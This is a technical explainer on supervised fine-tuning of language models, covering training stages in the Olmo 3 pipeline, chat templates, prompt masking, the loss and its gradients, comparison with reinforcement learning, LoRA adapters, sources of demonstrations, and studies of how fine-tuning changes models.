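# Supervised fine-tuning of language models: what it changes and why it is a separate stage

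## Base models and the stages of training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage of language model training in which developers take a network that has already learned to predict text and train it further on prompts paired with the responses it should give. SFT takes much less time and computation than the stage before it, but it affects much of what a user notices, such as whether the model answers a question, how long its answers are, what tone they take, and which requests it declines. Researchers disagree about how much the model learns during SFT. It may mostly select among abilities the network already had, or it may add knowledge and skills, and perhaps remove some. The answer depends on what the network was like before SFT.

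A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as common words, fragments of rarer ones, and punctuation marks. The software that splits text into tokens might divide "unhelpfully" into "un", "help" and "fully". Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

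The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 billion and 32 billion of them. Training changes the parameters in small steps, so that the tokens which really did come next in the training text get a higher probability. The usual measure of error for a single token is

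loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.61 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 when the probability is 0.8. A network that gets good at prediction learns a great deal about grammar and geography because both are useful for it, even though the training procedure contains no rules about either.

A base model is the network after this training and before any training on how to answer. It continues documents. If someone types "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?", a base model may continue with "How do I get candle wax off a tablecloth? Can I iron silk?", because many web pages list similar questions together. It might equally produce a forum reply or an advertisement for stain remover. If the same person types "To get red wine out of a wool jumper, first", the model will probably continue with laundry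 advice.

The word "supervised" refers to labels, which in machine learning are the outputs a model should produce for given inputs. In many older applications, a label was a single category, such as "spam". In SFT, the label is the entire target response, which may run to thousands of words. A prompt and its target response together form one demonstration. Pretraining text doesn't need this kind of labelling, because the target at each position is the next token in the document.

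The labels for SFT now often come from another model. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took most of the maths and code responses from QwQ-32B and used DeepSeek R1 for chat and safety prompts. They ran test cases on the generated code and discarded the code that failed. A prompt can have more than one right answer, and many of the maths prompts appear 16 times in the collection, each time with a different response.

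### The stages in one documented pipeline

Few developers publish their models' training data, but the Allen Institute did so for each stage of Olmo 3's training. The amounts below are for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, which writes out long reasoning before answering.

| Stage | What the model trains on | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.5 trillion tokens |
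| Midtraining | Selected web text, synthetic maths, code and question-answer data, some instructions | 100 billion tokens (two parallel runs, then merged) |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 100 billion tokens |
| SFT | Prompts with target responses | 2,253,916 examples |
| Preference training | Prompts with a better and a worse response | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a way of scoring the model's own response | 104,869 prompts |

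Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Web pages made up about 76% of Olmo 3's mixture, academic PDFs 14% and code 7%. The team held back question-answer sets and chat transcripts. These datasets are usually too small to matter among trillions of tokens, and they affect benchmark scores so much that including them would have made other data sources harder to compare.

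Midtraining continues next-token training on a much smaller set of documents, which developers choose to strengthen particular abilities. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that adding specialised data late in pretraining improved the institute's previous release on many benchmarks. In Olmo 3, midtraining raised the 7-billion-parameter model's combined maths score from 23.5 to 59.8.

This stage also makes the distinction between a base model and an assistant less clear. By token count, about 6% of Olmo 3's midtraining mixture is instruction data and another 8% is worked reasoning from other models. Part of the instruction data comes from an earlier SFT collection, with plain line breaks between the messages. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version with this material and one without, on the same number of tokens, and the first did better on every group of base-model tests (50.7 against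 48.8 on average). They use the name Olmo 3 Base for the network after midtraining and the long-context stage, which raised the amount of text it can handle at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. By then the network has been trained on millions of demonstrations as ordinary text. It is probably more likely to answer the question about the jumper than a base model from 2020 was, so claims about what "the base model" does need to be checked against the mixture it was trained on.

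SFT then trains the model on demonstrations. The team trained the Think model on about 2.25 million examples, going through them twice. They tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) in parallel, each on 256 graphics processors for 36 hours. Based on the published timings, each run used just under 1% of the processor time of pretraining.

Preference training shows the model two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO). For the Think model, a 32-billion-parameter model from another developer generated the better responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter model generated the worse ones. An experiment on a development version shows how different preference training is from imitation. The model averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on the better responses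 alone lowered the average to 64.5, while training the model to prefer those same responses over the worse ones raised it to 72.9. The team guesses that the better responses were by then no better than what the model had already learned to imitate, so it could still learn only from the contrast between the two.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, and each response's score determines how the parameters change. In Olmo 3's RL training, a program compares maths answers with a reference and runs code against test cases, and another language model grades open-ended chat.

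Developers use "post-training" for everything after pretraining and midtraining, including SFT, preference training and RL. Ettinger and colleagues compared several combinations on the 7-billion-parameter model, with one run of each. SFT alone averaged 70.1, SFT with RL 71.9, SFT with DPO 72.7, and all three together 74.1. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a member of the team concluded that neither SFT nor RL is enough by itself for models of this size.

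The order in the table is common, but developers vary it. The RL-Zero version of Olmo 3 goes from the base model straight to RL, with no SFT stage. The developers of GLM 4.5, a Chinese model, extended its context only after SFT. Olmo 3 Instruct, which is meant to give short, direct answers, went through SFT twice. The team started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and trained it on another 2,152,112 examples, then on 259,922 preference pairs and 171,950 RL prompts. The kind of training signal identifies a stage more than its position in the order does. Developers keep SFT separate from pretraining partly for practical reasons and partly to control the result.

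### From single tasks to assistants

Fine-tuning is older than chat assistants, and its purpose has changed. Before 2018, the best language systems learned mainly from large hand-labelled datasets, one for each task. In June 2018, OpenAI released GPT-1, which first learned to predict text and was then fine-tuned separately for each task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pretraining reduced the need for labelled data, but developers still needed a different fine-tuned model for each task.

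OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), with 175 billion parameters, could do many tasks without fine-tuning if the prompt contained a few worked examples. It did less well "zero-shot", when the prompt contained only a request. Instruction tuning was meant to improve zero-shot performance. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as plain-language instructions and fine-tuned a pretrained model of 137 billion parameters on the mixture. They tested the resulting model, FLAN, on types of task that the mixture had left out. It beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on several it beat GPT-3 with worked examples by a wide margin. The gain depended on the number of datasets, the size of the model and the natural-language wording of the instructions.

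*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reported the same kind of transfer for a model called T0, which often outperformed models many times its size. Variety mattered there too, especially the use of many different prompts. The new aim of fine-tuning was to get a model to do whatever task an instruction described, including tasks absent from the training data.

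Those tasks were still mostly academic ones with short answers. From 2022 developers fine-tuned models for the open-ended requests that people type, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT study early that year and ChatGPT at the end of it. They now had to choose example responses that showed how much to explain, when to ask for clarification and what to refuse, which benchmark answers don't show. Developers were now using fine-tuning to set a model's general manner of answering. They have since also used it to train reasoning models, with demonstrations that contain long stretches of working for the model to imitate.

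Olmo 3's Instruct data still includes 89,981 prompts from the older FLAN collection, about 4% of the total. Another 302,406 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

### Capability and default behaviour

The jumper example shows the difference between a model's capabilities and its default behaviour, which most arguments about SFT depend on. Default behaviour is what the model does when someone simply types a request. A model has a capability if suitable prompting or a little training can get it to do the task, whether or not it does so by default. The base model could give laundry advice, as the second wording showed, but it responded to the plain question by listing more questions. Elicitation means bringing out a capability the model already has rather than teaching it a new one. Ettinger and colleagues use the same word to describe their aim for Olmo 3 Base,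 which was to build a foundation from which post-training can easily elicit reasoning, tool use and instruction following.

Base models already have many abilities that SFT can elicit. Before SFT, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Base solved 80.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic word problems. Midtraining had given it much practice at such problems, but it already had a combined maths score of 48.4 after pretraining alone.

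A model can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with ability. Chat systems mark the beginning and end of each message with special tokens that never occur in ordinary text. In short trial runs, Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data with these tokens in midtraining, and the model's GSM8K score dropped from 49.43 to 0. When they kept the same layout but replaced the tokens with ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The model trained with the tokens had begun to emit them in its answers, and the team attributes the collapse mainly to the scoring software failing to find the answer in the output. The model could very likely still solve the problems. The team removed the tokens from midtraining and introduced them in the SFT stage instead.

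Other cases are harder to interpret. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 57.6 on the 2025 problems of AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The Instruct model of the same size started from that network and scored 7.2 after its own SFT. The team had removed the reasoning traces from the Instruct data, so the model learned to answer briefly, which could by itself explain most of the drop on problems that take pages of working. The network may also have lost some of the skill. Preference training and RL later raised the score to 32.5, but they used about 430,000 prompts in total, too much training to show whether the skill had survived SFT or was relearned. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to prompt the model to reason at length, or retrain it briefly on reasoning traces, and measure how much of the original score returned and how quickly.

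## How supervised fine-tuning works, step by step

The model receives a demonstration as one sequence of tokens, just as it receives a web page in pretraining. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and publishes training software, uses a short example in which the prompt is "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?" and the target response is "The sun." An SFT run may involve millions of demonstrations, but each goes through the same steps as this one.

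### From a conversation to tokens

A program first applies a chat template, which is a rule for writing a conversation as a single string. In the template for the model Zephyr-7B, the string begins with a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the question, a token that ends the turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the answer "The sun." and another end token. Many templates also begin with a system message that gives the assistant general directions. The tokeniser then converts the string into a list of numbers, one for each token.

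The choice of markers is arbitrary, but the model comes to depend on it. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct share a base model but were fine-tuned with different markers. According to Hugging Face, models like these perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. When someone uses the finished model, the software writes the conversation in the same template and stops just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the text from there, and SFT has made an answer the likely continuation. If the software leaves out the opening marker, the model may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying.

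The end token after the response is also a training target, because the model has to learn when to stop. A model that hasn't learned this can appear to lack ability. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that each received 51,200 updates on long reasoning examples. One version trained once on each of 51,200 examples and correctly answered 13% of the questions in GPQA, a difficult science test. Another trained 16 times on each of 3,200 examples and correctly answered 40%. The first version reached an end token in only 31% of its attempts, compared with 99% for the second. Among the attempts that reached an end token, 43% of the first version's and 41% of the second's were correct. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from finishing the answer, although the first version may have finished mainly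 on the easier questions.

### The loss on one response

The model processes the whole sequence and outputs, at every position, a probability for each token that could come next. The training program compares each output with the actual next token in the sequence. When the model predicts the third token of the response, its input is the prompt and the first two tokens of the demonstration, even if it would have written something else. This method, called teacher forcing, lets the program compute the loss for a whole response without having the model write anything.

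The loss for one demonstration is

loss = −Σₜ log p(response token t | prompt, response tokens before t)

Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, which add up to about 4.6. The probability of the whole response is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, and −log 0.01 is the same total.

Training programs usually work with the mean, which here is 1.54. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form of the loss, which sums over all the responses in the dataset and divides by the total number of response tokens. Every token then counts equally, so a 1,000-token response has 100 times the weight of a 10-token one. If a dataset mixes short chat replies with long worked solutions, most of the training signal comes from the solutions.

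### Why the prompt is usually left out

The sum above covers only the response. Training programs usually "mask" the prompt, meaning they leave its tokens out of the loss. The software documented in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* replaces the label with −100 at each position it should ignore, and the loss function skips those positions.

A finished assistant never has to write the user's message, so there is little reason to train it to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that loss on the prompt can lead the model to memorise prompts instead of learning to respond to them, and that it wastes gradient signal. For example, if a prompt contains a 900-token article and the response is a 30-token summary, about 97% of the tokens in an unmasked loss belong to the article. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), the report on an Arabic-centred model, also notes that masking avoids penalising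 short responses.

The model still receives the masked prompt as input. Each response token's probability depends on the prompt, so the update also changes how the network processes the prompt, but it doesn't directly train the network to produce it.

The evidence that masking is the best choice is mixed. Chatterjee and colleagues gave prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1 and tried 35 combinations on five models and three datasets, for a total of 525 training runs. Standard SFT, which has a prompt weight of 0 and a response weight of 1, did not have the best average score in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best combination beat it by 6.55% on average, but the gain was below 3% in more than half of the pairings. The average probably overstates the benefit, because the team appears to have picked the best combination using the same benchmarks it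 reports, and the best of 35 runs will usually beat any one run partly by luck. Some of the other combinations were also almost the same as standard SFT, because lowering the response weight when the prompt weight is 0 only scales down the whole loss.

Masking looks better when the results are broken down by benchmark. A prompt weight of 0 was best in 32 of 75 cases, although only 5 of the 35 weight combinations included it. Giving the prompt and response full, equal weight, as in ordinary pretraining, produced the best average in only one of the 15 pairings. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), however, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 30,000 synthetic examples averaged slightly lower with masking (38.7) than without it (39.4). Masking is a sensible default, and getting it slightly wrong seems to do little harm in most settings.

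Some people accidentally skip masking the prompt. Hugging Face's trainer masks it by default when the data comes as separate prompts and completions. For chat data, the user has to turn on a setting that restricts the loss to the assistant's messages.

### From the loss to an update

The model doesn't output probabilities directly. For each token in the vocabulary it outputs a raw score called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

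pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The gradient shows how the loss would change if each logit rose a little. For this loss it has a simple form. It is pᵢ − 1 for the correct token and pᵢ for every other token. Training moves the logits in the opposite direction to the gradient. Here is one step of size 1 for a vocabulary of three tokens, where the second token is the one in the demonstration:

| | Token A | Token B (correct) | Token C |
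|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient on the logit | 0.70 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| Change in the logit | −0.70 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| Probability after | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The probability of the correct token rises from 0.20 to about 0.50, and its loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69. Almost all of the increase comes from token A, which the model had favoured. Token A may also have been a good continuation, but the loss does not measure that.

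The push is larger when the token was less expected. If the model already gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that token's logit is only −0.01. SFT therefore changes the model most where a demonstration differs from what the model would have written. For a base model, this is often in the first few tokens of a response, where it has to start answering instead of adding another question.

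Real training can't adjust the logits separately for each prompt. The logits come from the network's weights, so the program works backwards through the layers to find how the loss depends on each weight, averages this over a batch of demonstrations, and changes each weight by a small amount:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Most training programs also rescale the step for each weight according to its recent gradients.

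The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update for one demonstration also changes its answers to others. For a small step, it is possible to estimate by how much. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of a token in the demonstration, and gⱼ the gradient for some other token after some other prompt. Then

change in log p(token j) ≈ learning rate × (gᵢ · gⱼ)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the first token also makes the second more likely. If they point in opposite directions, the second becomes less likely, and if they are at right angles, its probability barely changes. In *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, September 2025), John Schulman uses this approximation to reason about short fine-tuning runs.

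SFT is useful only because of this spread, since a few thousand demonstrations have to affect the answers to millions of prompts that have no demonstration. Chatterjee and colleagues found that even training on the prompts alone, with no loss on any response, often improved instruction following over the base model. The spread also has unwanted effects. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on single tasks and found changes in internal features that had no evident connection to the task. The study used only this one model, which had already been instruction-tuned, and another language model sorted the features, so it provides little evidence of how large such effects are elsewhere.

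### What differs from pretraining

The loss for a single token is the same in pretraining and SFT. *Jais and Jais-chat* describes SFT as the pretraining objective with the prompt masked, which fits most SFT runs. The two stages differ in their data and settings. The table uses published values for two 7-billion-parameter models from the Olmo family because their two reports together show these differences most clearly.

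| | Pretraining (Olmo 3 7B) | SFT (Olmo Hybrid 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Documents | Conversations in a chat template |
| Tokens in the loss | All | Responses only |
| Peak learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tokens per update | About 4.2 million | About 1 million |
| Total tokens | 5.93 trillion | 3.4 billion (Instruct), 47.6 billion (Think) |
| Loss per token | −log p(next token) | −log p(next token) |

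The SFT totals come from *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) and include masked prompt tokens, so even fewer tokens contribute to the loss. Even with these included, the Instruct total is less than a thousandth of what Ettinger and colleagues used for pretraining. Because the learning rate is lower, each update makes a smaller change to a network that already works well.

The data is the least reliable way to tell the stages apart, as Olmo 3's midtraining mixture showed. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model whose pretraining mixture, from the second phase onwards, includes SFT datasets.

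Developers also tend to repeat SFT data more than pretraining data. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) went through the demonstrations 16 times when training InstructGPT. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass, which is usually a sign that a model is memorising its training data. But people continued to prefer the answers of models with more training, so the team chose the final version using a model of human preferences instead of the loss. The loss measures how well a model predicts the exact wording of new demonstrations, which is only loosely related to the quality of its own answers.

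### How SFT differs from reinforcement learning

SFT and RL both change the log-probability of a response. In SFT, somebody supplies the response, and every update raises its probability. In RL, the model writes the response, and a score determines whether its probability goes up or down.

The RL experiments in *LoRA Without Regret* use a simple method. The model writes several responses to the same maths problem, and each correct one gets a reward of 1. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward to get its "advantage". If one response out of four is correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The program multiplies each response's gradient by its advantage, which makes wrong responses less likely.

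Suppose the model in the three-token example wrote token A as part of a wrong response. With an advantage of −0.25 and the same step size, token A's probability drops from 0.70 to about 0.67. The probabilities of tokens B and C rise slightly, to about 0.22 and 0.11, but the update contains no information about which of them was right.

The SFT loss has no way to mark a response as bad. If one sentence in a demonstration is false, training raises its probability just as it does for the true ones. A developer with a large collection of bad answers can only discard them or write better answers to the same prompts for SFT. Using the bad answers directly requires RL or preference training.

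In RL, the model can learn only from responses it produces. If all four attempts at a problem are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. A demonstration can contain a response that the model would almost never write. This is one reason developers usually do SFT first, so that RL starts from a model that already gives reasonable answers some of the time. Ouyang and colleagues started their RL stage from the SFT model and added a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model's probabilities.

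SFT also differs from RL in using teacher forcing, which means the model always predicts the next token after a correct beginning. In use, the model has to continue from its own tokens, including its mistakes, and demonstrations seldom show how to recover from a mistake. RL trains on the model's own text, so it rewards recoveries that lead to a right answer.

SFT also supplies much more information per response than this kind of RL. Thinking Machines estimates that SFT provides an amount proportional to the number of tokens in the response, while RL provides about one bit per response, because it gives only a single score at the end. When responses are thousands of tokens long, RL therefore provides roughly a thousandth as much information per token. In the company's example, RL on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each could provide at most about 320,000 bits. The company adds that other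 RL algorithms might extract more.

### Training all the weights or a small adapter

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network. This takes a lot of memory because the program must store a gradient and running statistics for each weight, often at higher precision than the weight itself. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning takes about ten times as much hardware as running the same model.

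Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper alternative that researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021. A network consists largely of matrices of weights. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales the correction. Only A and B change during training. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original at first.

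A square matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, a typical size in a 7-billion-parameter model, has 16,777,216 weights. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 for that matrix has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many. The saving in computation is smaller, because training still has to run data forwards and backwards through the frozen matrix. Thinking Machines calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. A company can also keep one copy of the original model in memory and serve many adapters with it.

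An adapter can't represent every possible change to W, so it may fall short if SFT needs a change outside its range. Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models with ranks from 1 to 512 on an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset, trying a range of learning rates for each. High-rank adapters reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on the rank, as if they had run out of capacity. For RL, even rank 1 was enough, which fits the estimate that RL provides little information.

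Whether LoRA matched full fine-tuning depended on the training setup. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so comparing them at the same learning rate would be misleading. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. LoRA also needed adapters on the network's feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. Models with adapters only on the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, did worse even with the same number of trainable weights.

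The supervised results in that article are based on loss, which, as the InstructGPT runs showed, does not always track answer quality. Baseten, a company that sells AI infrastructure, reports similar results for task performance. In its experiment on writing clinical notes, adapters of rank 8 and above kept up with full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, but ranks 1 and 4 did not. *LoFT* (2025), by contrast, describes LoRA as often slower to converge and sometimes less accurate than full fine-tuning, though the paper proposes a rival method, which looks better if LoRA falls short.

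LoRA and full fine-tuning can also change a model in different ways even when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, broke the trained matrices down into their main directions and found very different structures. Two models can fit the same demonstrations equally well and still differ on prompts unlike those demonstrations. For datasets of ordinary size, a well-configured adapter is probably a good substitute for full fine-tuning if the aim is performance on the trained task, but there is less reason to assume that its side effects are the same.

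### Where demonstrations come from

Since the loss treats every response as correct, the model's behaviour depends heavily on who or what wrote the responses. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors to write them. The SFT set had about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and some submitted by OpenAI's customers. The team also fine-tuned two other GPT-3 models, one on roughly a million examples from FLAN and the other on about as many from T0. On customers' prompts, both did slightly worse than the model trained on the contractors' responses. Ouyang and colleagues point out that customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, while the academic datasets consist largely of tasks that are easy to grade. The comparison favours the contractors' data, because the test prompts came from the same source as many of the training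 prompts. But it does suggest that a small dataset resembling real use can be more useful than a far larger one made up mostly of other tasks.

Human demonstrations can be selected from existing text instead of written specifically for training. Most of the 1,000 examples in LIMA, one of the datasets in Chatterjee and colleagues' study, were selected from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow.

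Responses from a stronger model cost much less than human-written ones. The Alpaca dataset has 52,000 instruction-response pairs generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and Olmo 3's reasoning demonstrations came from other developers' models. A model trained on such responses picks up the stronger model's habits and mistakes along with its skills, so developers filter the responses first. Developers also combine sources. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes how OLMo 2's developers selected existing instruction datasets and added synthetic data.

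Developers can also fine-tune a model on its own responses. They have it answer each prompt several times and keep the responses that pass a check, such as having the correct final answer or working code. If the model solves a problem in 25% of its attempts, 16 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one correct solution. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance is about 15%. The method therefore makes the model more reliable at things it can already sometimes do, but helps little with problems it almost never solves.

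Fine-tuning on only the good responses is close to RL. For the first update, it gives the same gradient as RL with a reward of 1 for each kept response and 0 for each discarded one, without subtracting the average reward. The discarded responses add nothing to this gradient.

### Deleting the instruction before training

A developer can also have the model generate responses under an instruction, then leave that instruction out of the training data. Suppose the developer wants the model to correct false assumptions in questions such as "Why is the moon bigger than the sun?" The developer adds the instruction "If the question assumes something false, point that out before answering" to a large number of prompts and collects the model's responses. The developer then deletes the instruction and fine-tunes the model on the bare questions paired with those responses.

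The responses come from p(response | instruction, question), and training fits p(response | question) to them. The loss is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so that the model answers the question alone as it previously did with the instruction.

Deleting the instruction from the training prompts gives the model something to learn. Suppose the model begins with a correction 60% of the time with the instruction and 5% of the time without it, and that a particular first token marks the correction. Averaged over many sampled responses, the gradient on that token's logit is the current probability minus the target, 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55. Training raises the probability until it reaches 0.60. If the developer had left the instruction in, the average gradient at the start would be 0.60 − 0.60 = 0, because the model would be imitating responses it already gives under the same conditions.

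The model corrects false assumptions by default because training has attached this behaviour to ordinary questions like the ones users type, instead of to a special request. How far the behaviour extends to other questions depends on the shared weights, so the developer needs prompts that cover many subjects and phrasings. It also helps to include questions with no false assumption, or the model may start correcting people who were right.

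The developer can go beyond the original 60% by discarding responses that ignored the instruction. The developer also needs to discard responses that mention it. If some begin "As you asked, I'll check the assumption first", the model will learn to refer to a request that nobody made. The method only works if the model can already follow the instruction when prompted. Training then makes that behaviour the default, without the prompt.

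## What changes in the answers and inside the network

Researchers have measured the effects of SFT using people's preferences between answers, benchmark scores, the probabilities of single tokens, and the network's weights and activations. The change looks large by some of these measures and small by others.

### How people rated the answers

In the 2022 InstructGPT study, human raters compared pretrained GPT-3, GPT-3 after SFT, and the SFT model after further training with RL. Ouyang and colleagues had found contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to write about 13,000 demonstrations. Nearly all the prompts were in English, and the contractors had to work out what the user wanted from each one and skip it if the task was very unclear. Helpfulness to the user came first when they wrote demonstrations, but when contractors later judged the models' answers,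 the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The team measured how often raters preferred each model's answer to that of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. From worst to best, the ranking was plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt, the SFT model, and the RL model. The worked-example prompt was a fairly strong baseline, because two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for good prompts and the team kept the one that scored highest with its model of human preferences.

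Raters preferred the largest RL model's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, to prompted GPT-3's 71% of the time, and to the SFT model's 73% of the time. Only the last comparison isolates a single stage, RL. Treating the rates as odds that multiply from one comparison to the next gives a rough estimate for SFT. A rate of 85% means odds of 5.7 to 1, and 73% means odds of 2.7 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives the SFT model odds of about 2 to 1 over plain GPT-3, or a win two times in three. The same method puts the SFT model about level with prompted GPT-3, although raters ranked it higher, so the estimate is crude. But it suggests that SFT and RL each contributed a good deal, and that SFT's gain over a carefully chosen prompt was modest.

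In the study's best-known result, raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model had also gone through RL, so the result doesn't show what SFT can do alone. The same is true of the finding that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers on tasks such as summarising a given text, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Some of the preference could come from the choice of raters and prompts. Many raters had also produced training data, and customers had written the prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage. However, contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences, and the results changed little on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Raters in the main group agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so even a clearly better model could not have won every comparison.

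### Which demonstrations raise benchmark scores

InstructGPT started from one family of base models. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues studied more generally what makes demonstrations useful. They fine-tuned 12 base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10 English datasets, producing 1,070 models, some with full fine-tuning and some with LoRA. Most runs used 1,000 examples drawn at random from one dataset, so that larger datasets had no advantage. The team tested the models on 12 benchmarks for maths, coding, knowledge, exam questions and instruction following, and based its main results on 10 of the 12 base models.

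The choice of dataset made a large difference. Alpaca and UltraChat, which contain general requests, raised scores fairly consistently. FLAN lowered most scores, except on Natural Questions, a test whose training questions are part of FLAN. Maths data helped most with maths. Code data helped with coding and with a wider range of other tasks than maths data did. LIMA, whose examples were carefully selected, gave no large gains here over Alpaca and UltraChat.

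The best predictor of a gain was the base model's perplexity on the training data, which measures how surprising the model finds the text:

perplexity = exp(mean loss per token)

The three-token response in the previous section had a mean loss of 1.54, so its perplexity is about 4.6, equivalent to choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens at each step. Across many of the models and benchmarks, datasets with lower perplexity led to larger improvements. Average example length was only modestly related to the gains, and topic similarity between the training data and the benchmark also predicted them less well than perplexity did.

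A model gains most from text it already finds likely, even though the loss pushes hardest on unlikely tokens. Harada and colleagues suggest that this is because such data requires little new learning or unlearning. If a demonstration has an unfamiliar format or style, much of the update goes into reproducing it, and because the weights are shared, the update may disturb abilities that were working. A more familiar demonstration changes the model less, and more of the change may go into answering the request.

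Low perplexity can't be the whole aim, though, because a model's own unfiltered answers are very predictable to it, and training on them changes nothing on average. The study is also correlational and has only ten datasets, which differ in many ways at once. Alpaca's responses, for example, are written by a model, and such text tends to be direct and well organised as well as predictable. A stronger test would be to rewrite the same answers in more and less familiar wording and compare the results. Harada and colleagues point out that perplexity also depends on the tokeniser, so comparisons between models with different tokenisers are less reliable.

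For three of the base models, the team compared 1,000 examples with 20,000 from the same dataset and found no consistent gain in accuracy from the larger sample. This fits the idea that much of SFT's effect on a general benchmark happens early. It is weaker evidence about specialised training. Developers of reasoning models such as Olmo 3 Think use millions of demonstrations and want long solutions that a 7-billion-parameter base model rarely writes.

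A fine-tuned model's overall pattern of predictions depended more on its base model than on its training data. Harada and colleagues measured the likelihoods that 757 of the fine-tuned models assigned to text from 1,950 benchmark questions, then drew a map that placed models with similar likelihoods close together. The models grouped almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by training data. For three base models, the team also plotted how the fine-tuned models changed over ten passes through the data, and models trained on different datasets moved towards a shared region. SFT may therefore have a common effect, something like a general shift towards answering, in addition to the effects specific to each dataset. Reducing many dimensions to a two-dimensional map distorts distances, so the grouping is better evidence than the exact paths.

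### Which tokens change

Benchmark scores don't show which parts of an answer tuning changed. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base and tuned models token by token. They recorded the tuned model's answer to a question, taking the most probable token at each step. Then, for each position in that answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and checked where the tuned model's next token ranked by probability in the base model's predictions.

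Suppose the tuned model answers the question about the jumper with "To remove the wine, first blot the stain". To check the word "blot", the researchers would give the base model the question followed by "To remove the wine, first". If "blot" is also the base model's top choice, the position is "unshifted". If it ranks second or third, the position is "marginal", and if it ranks lower, the position is "shifted".

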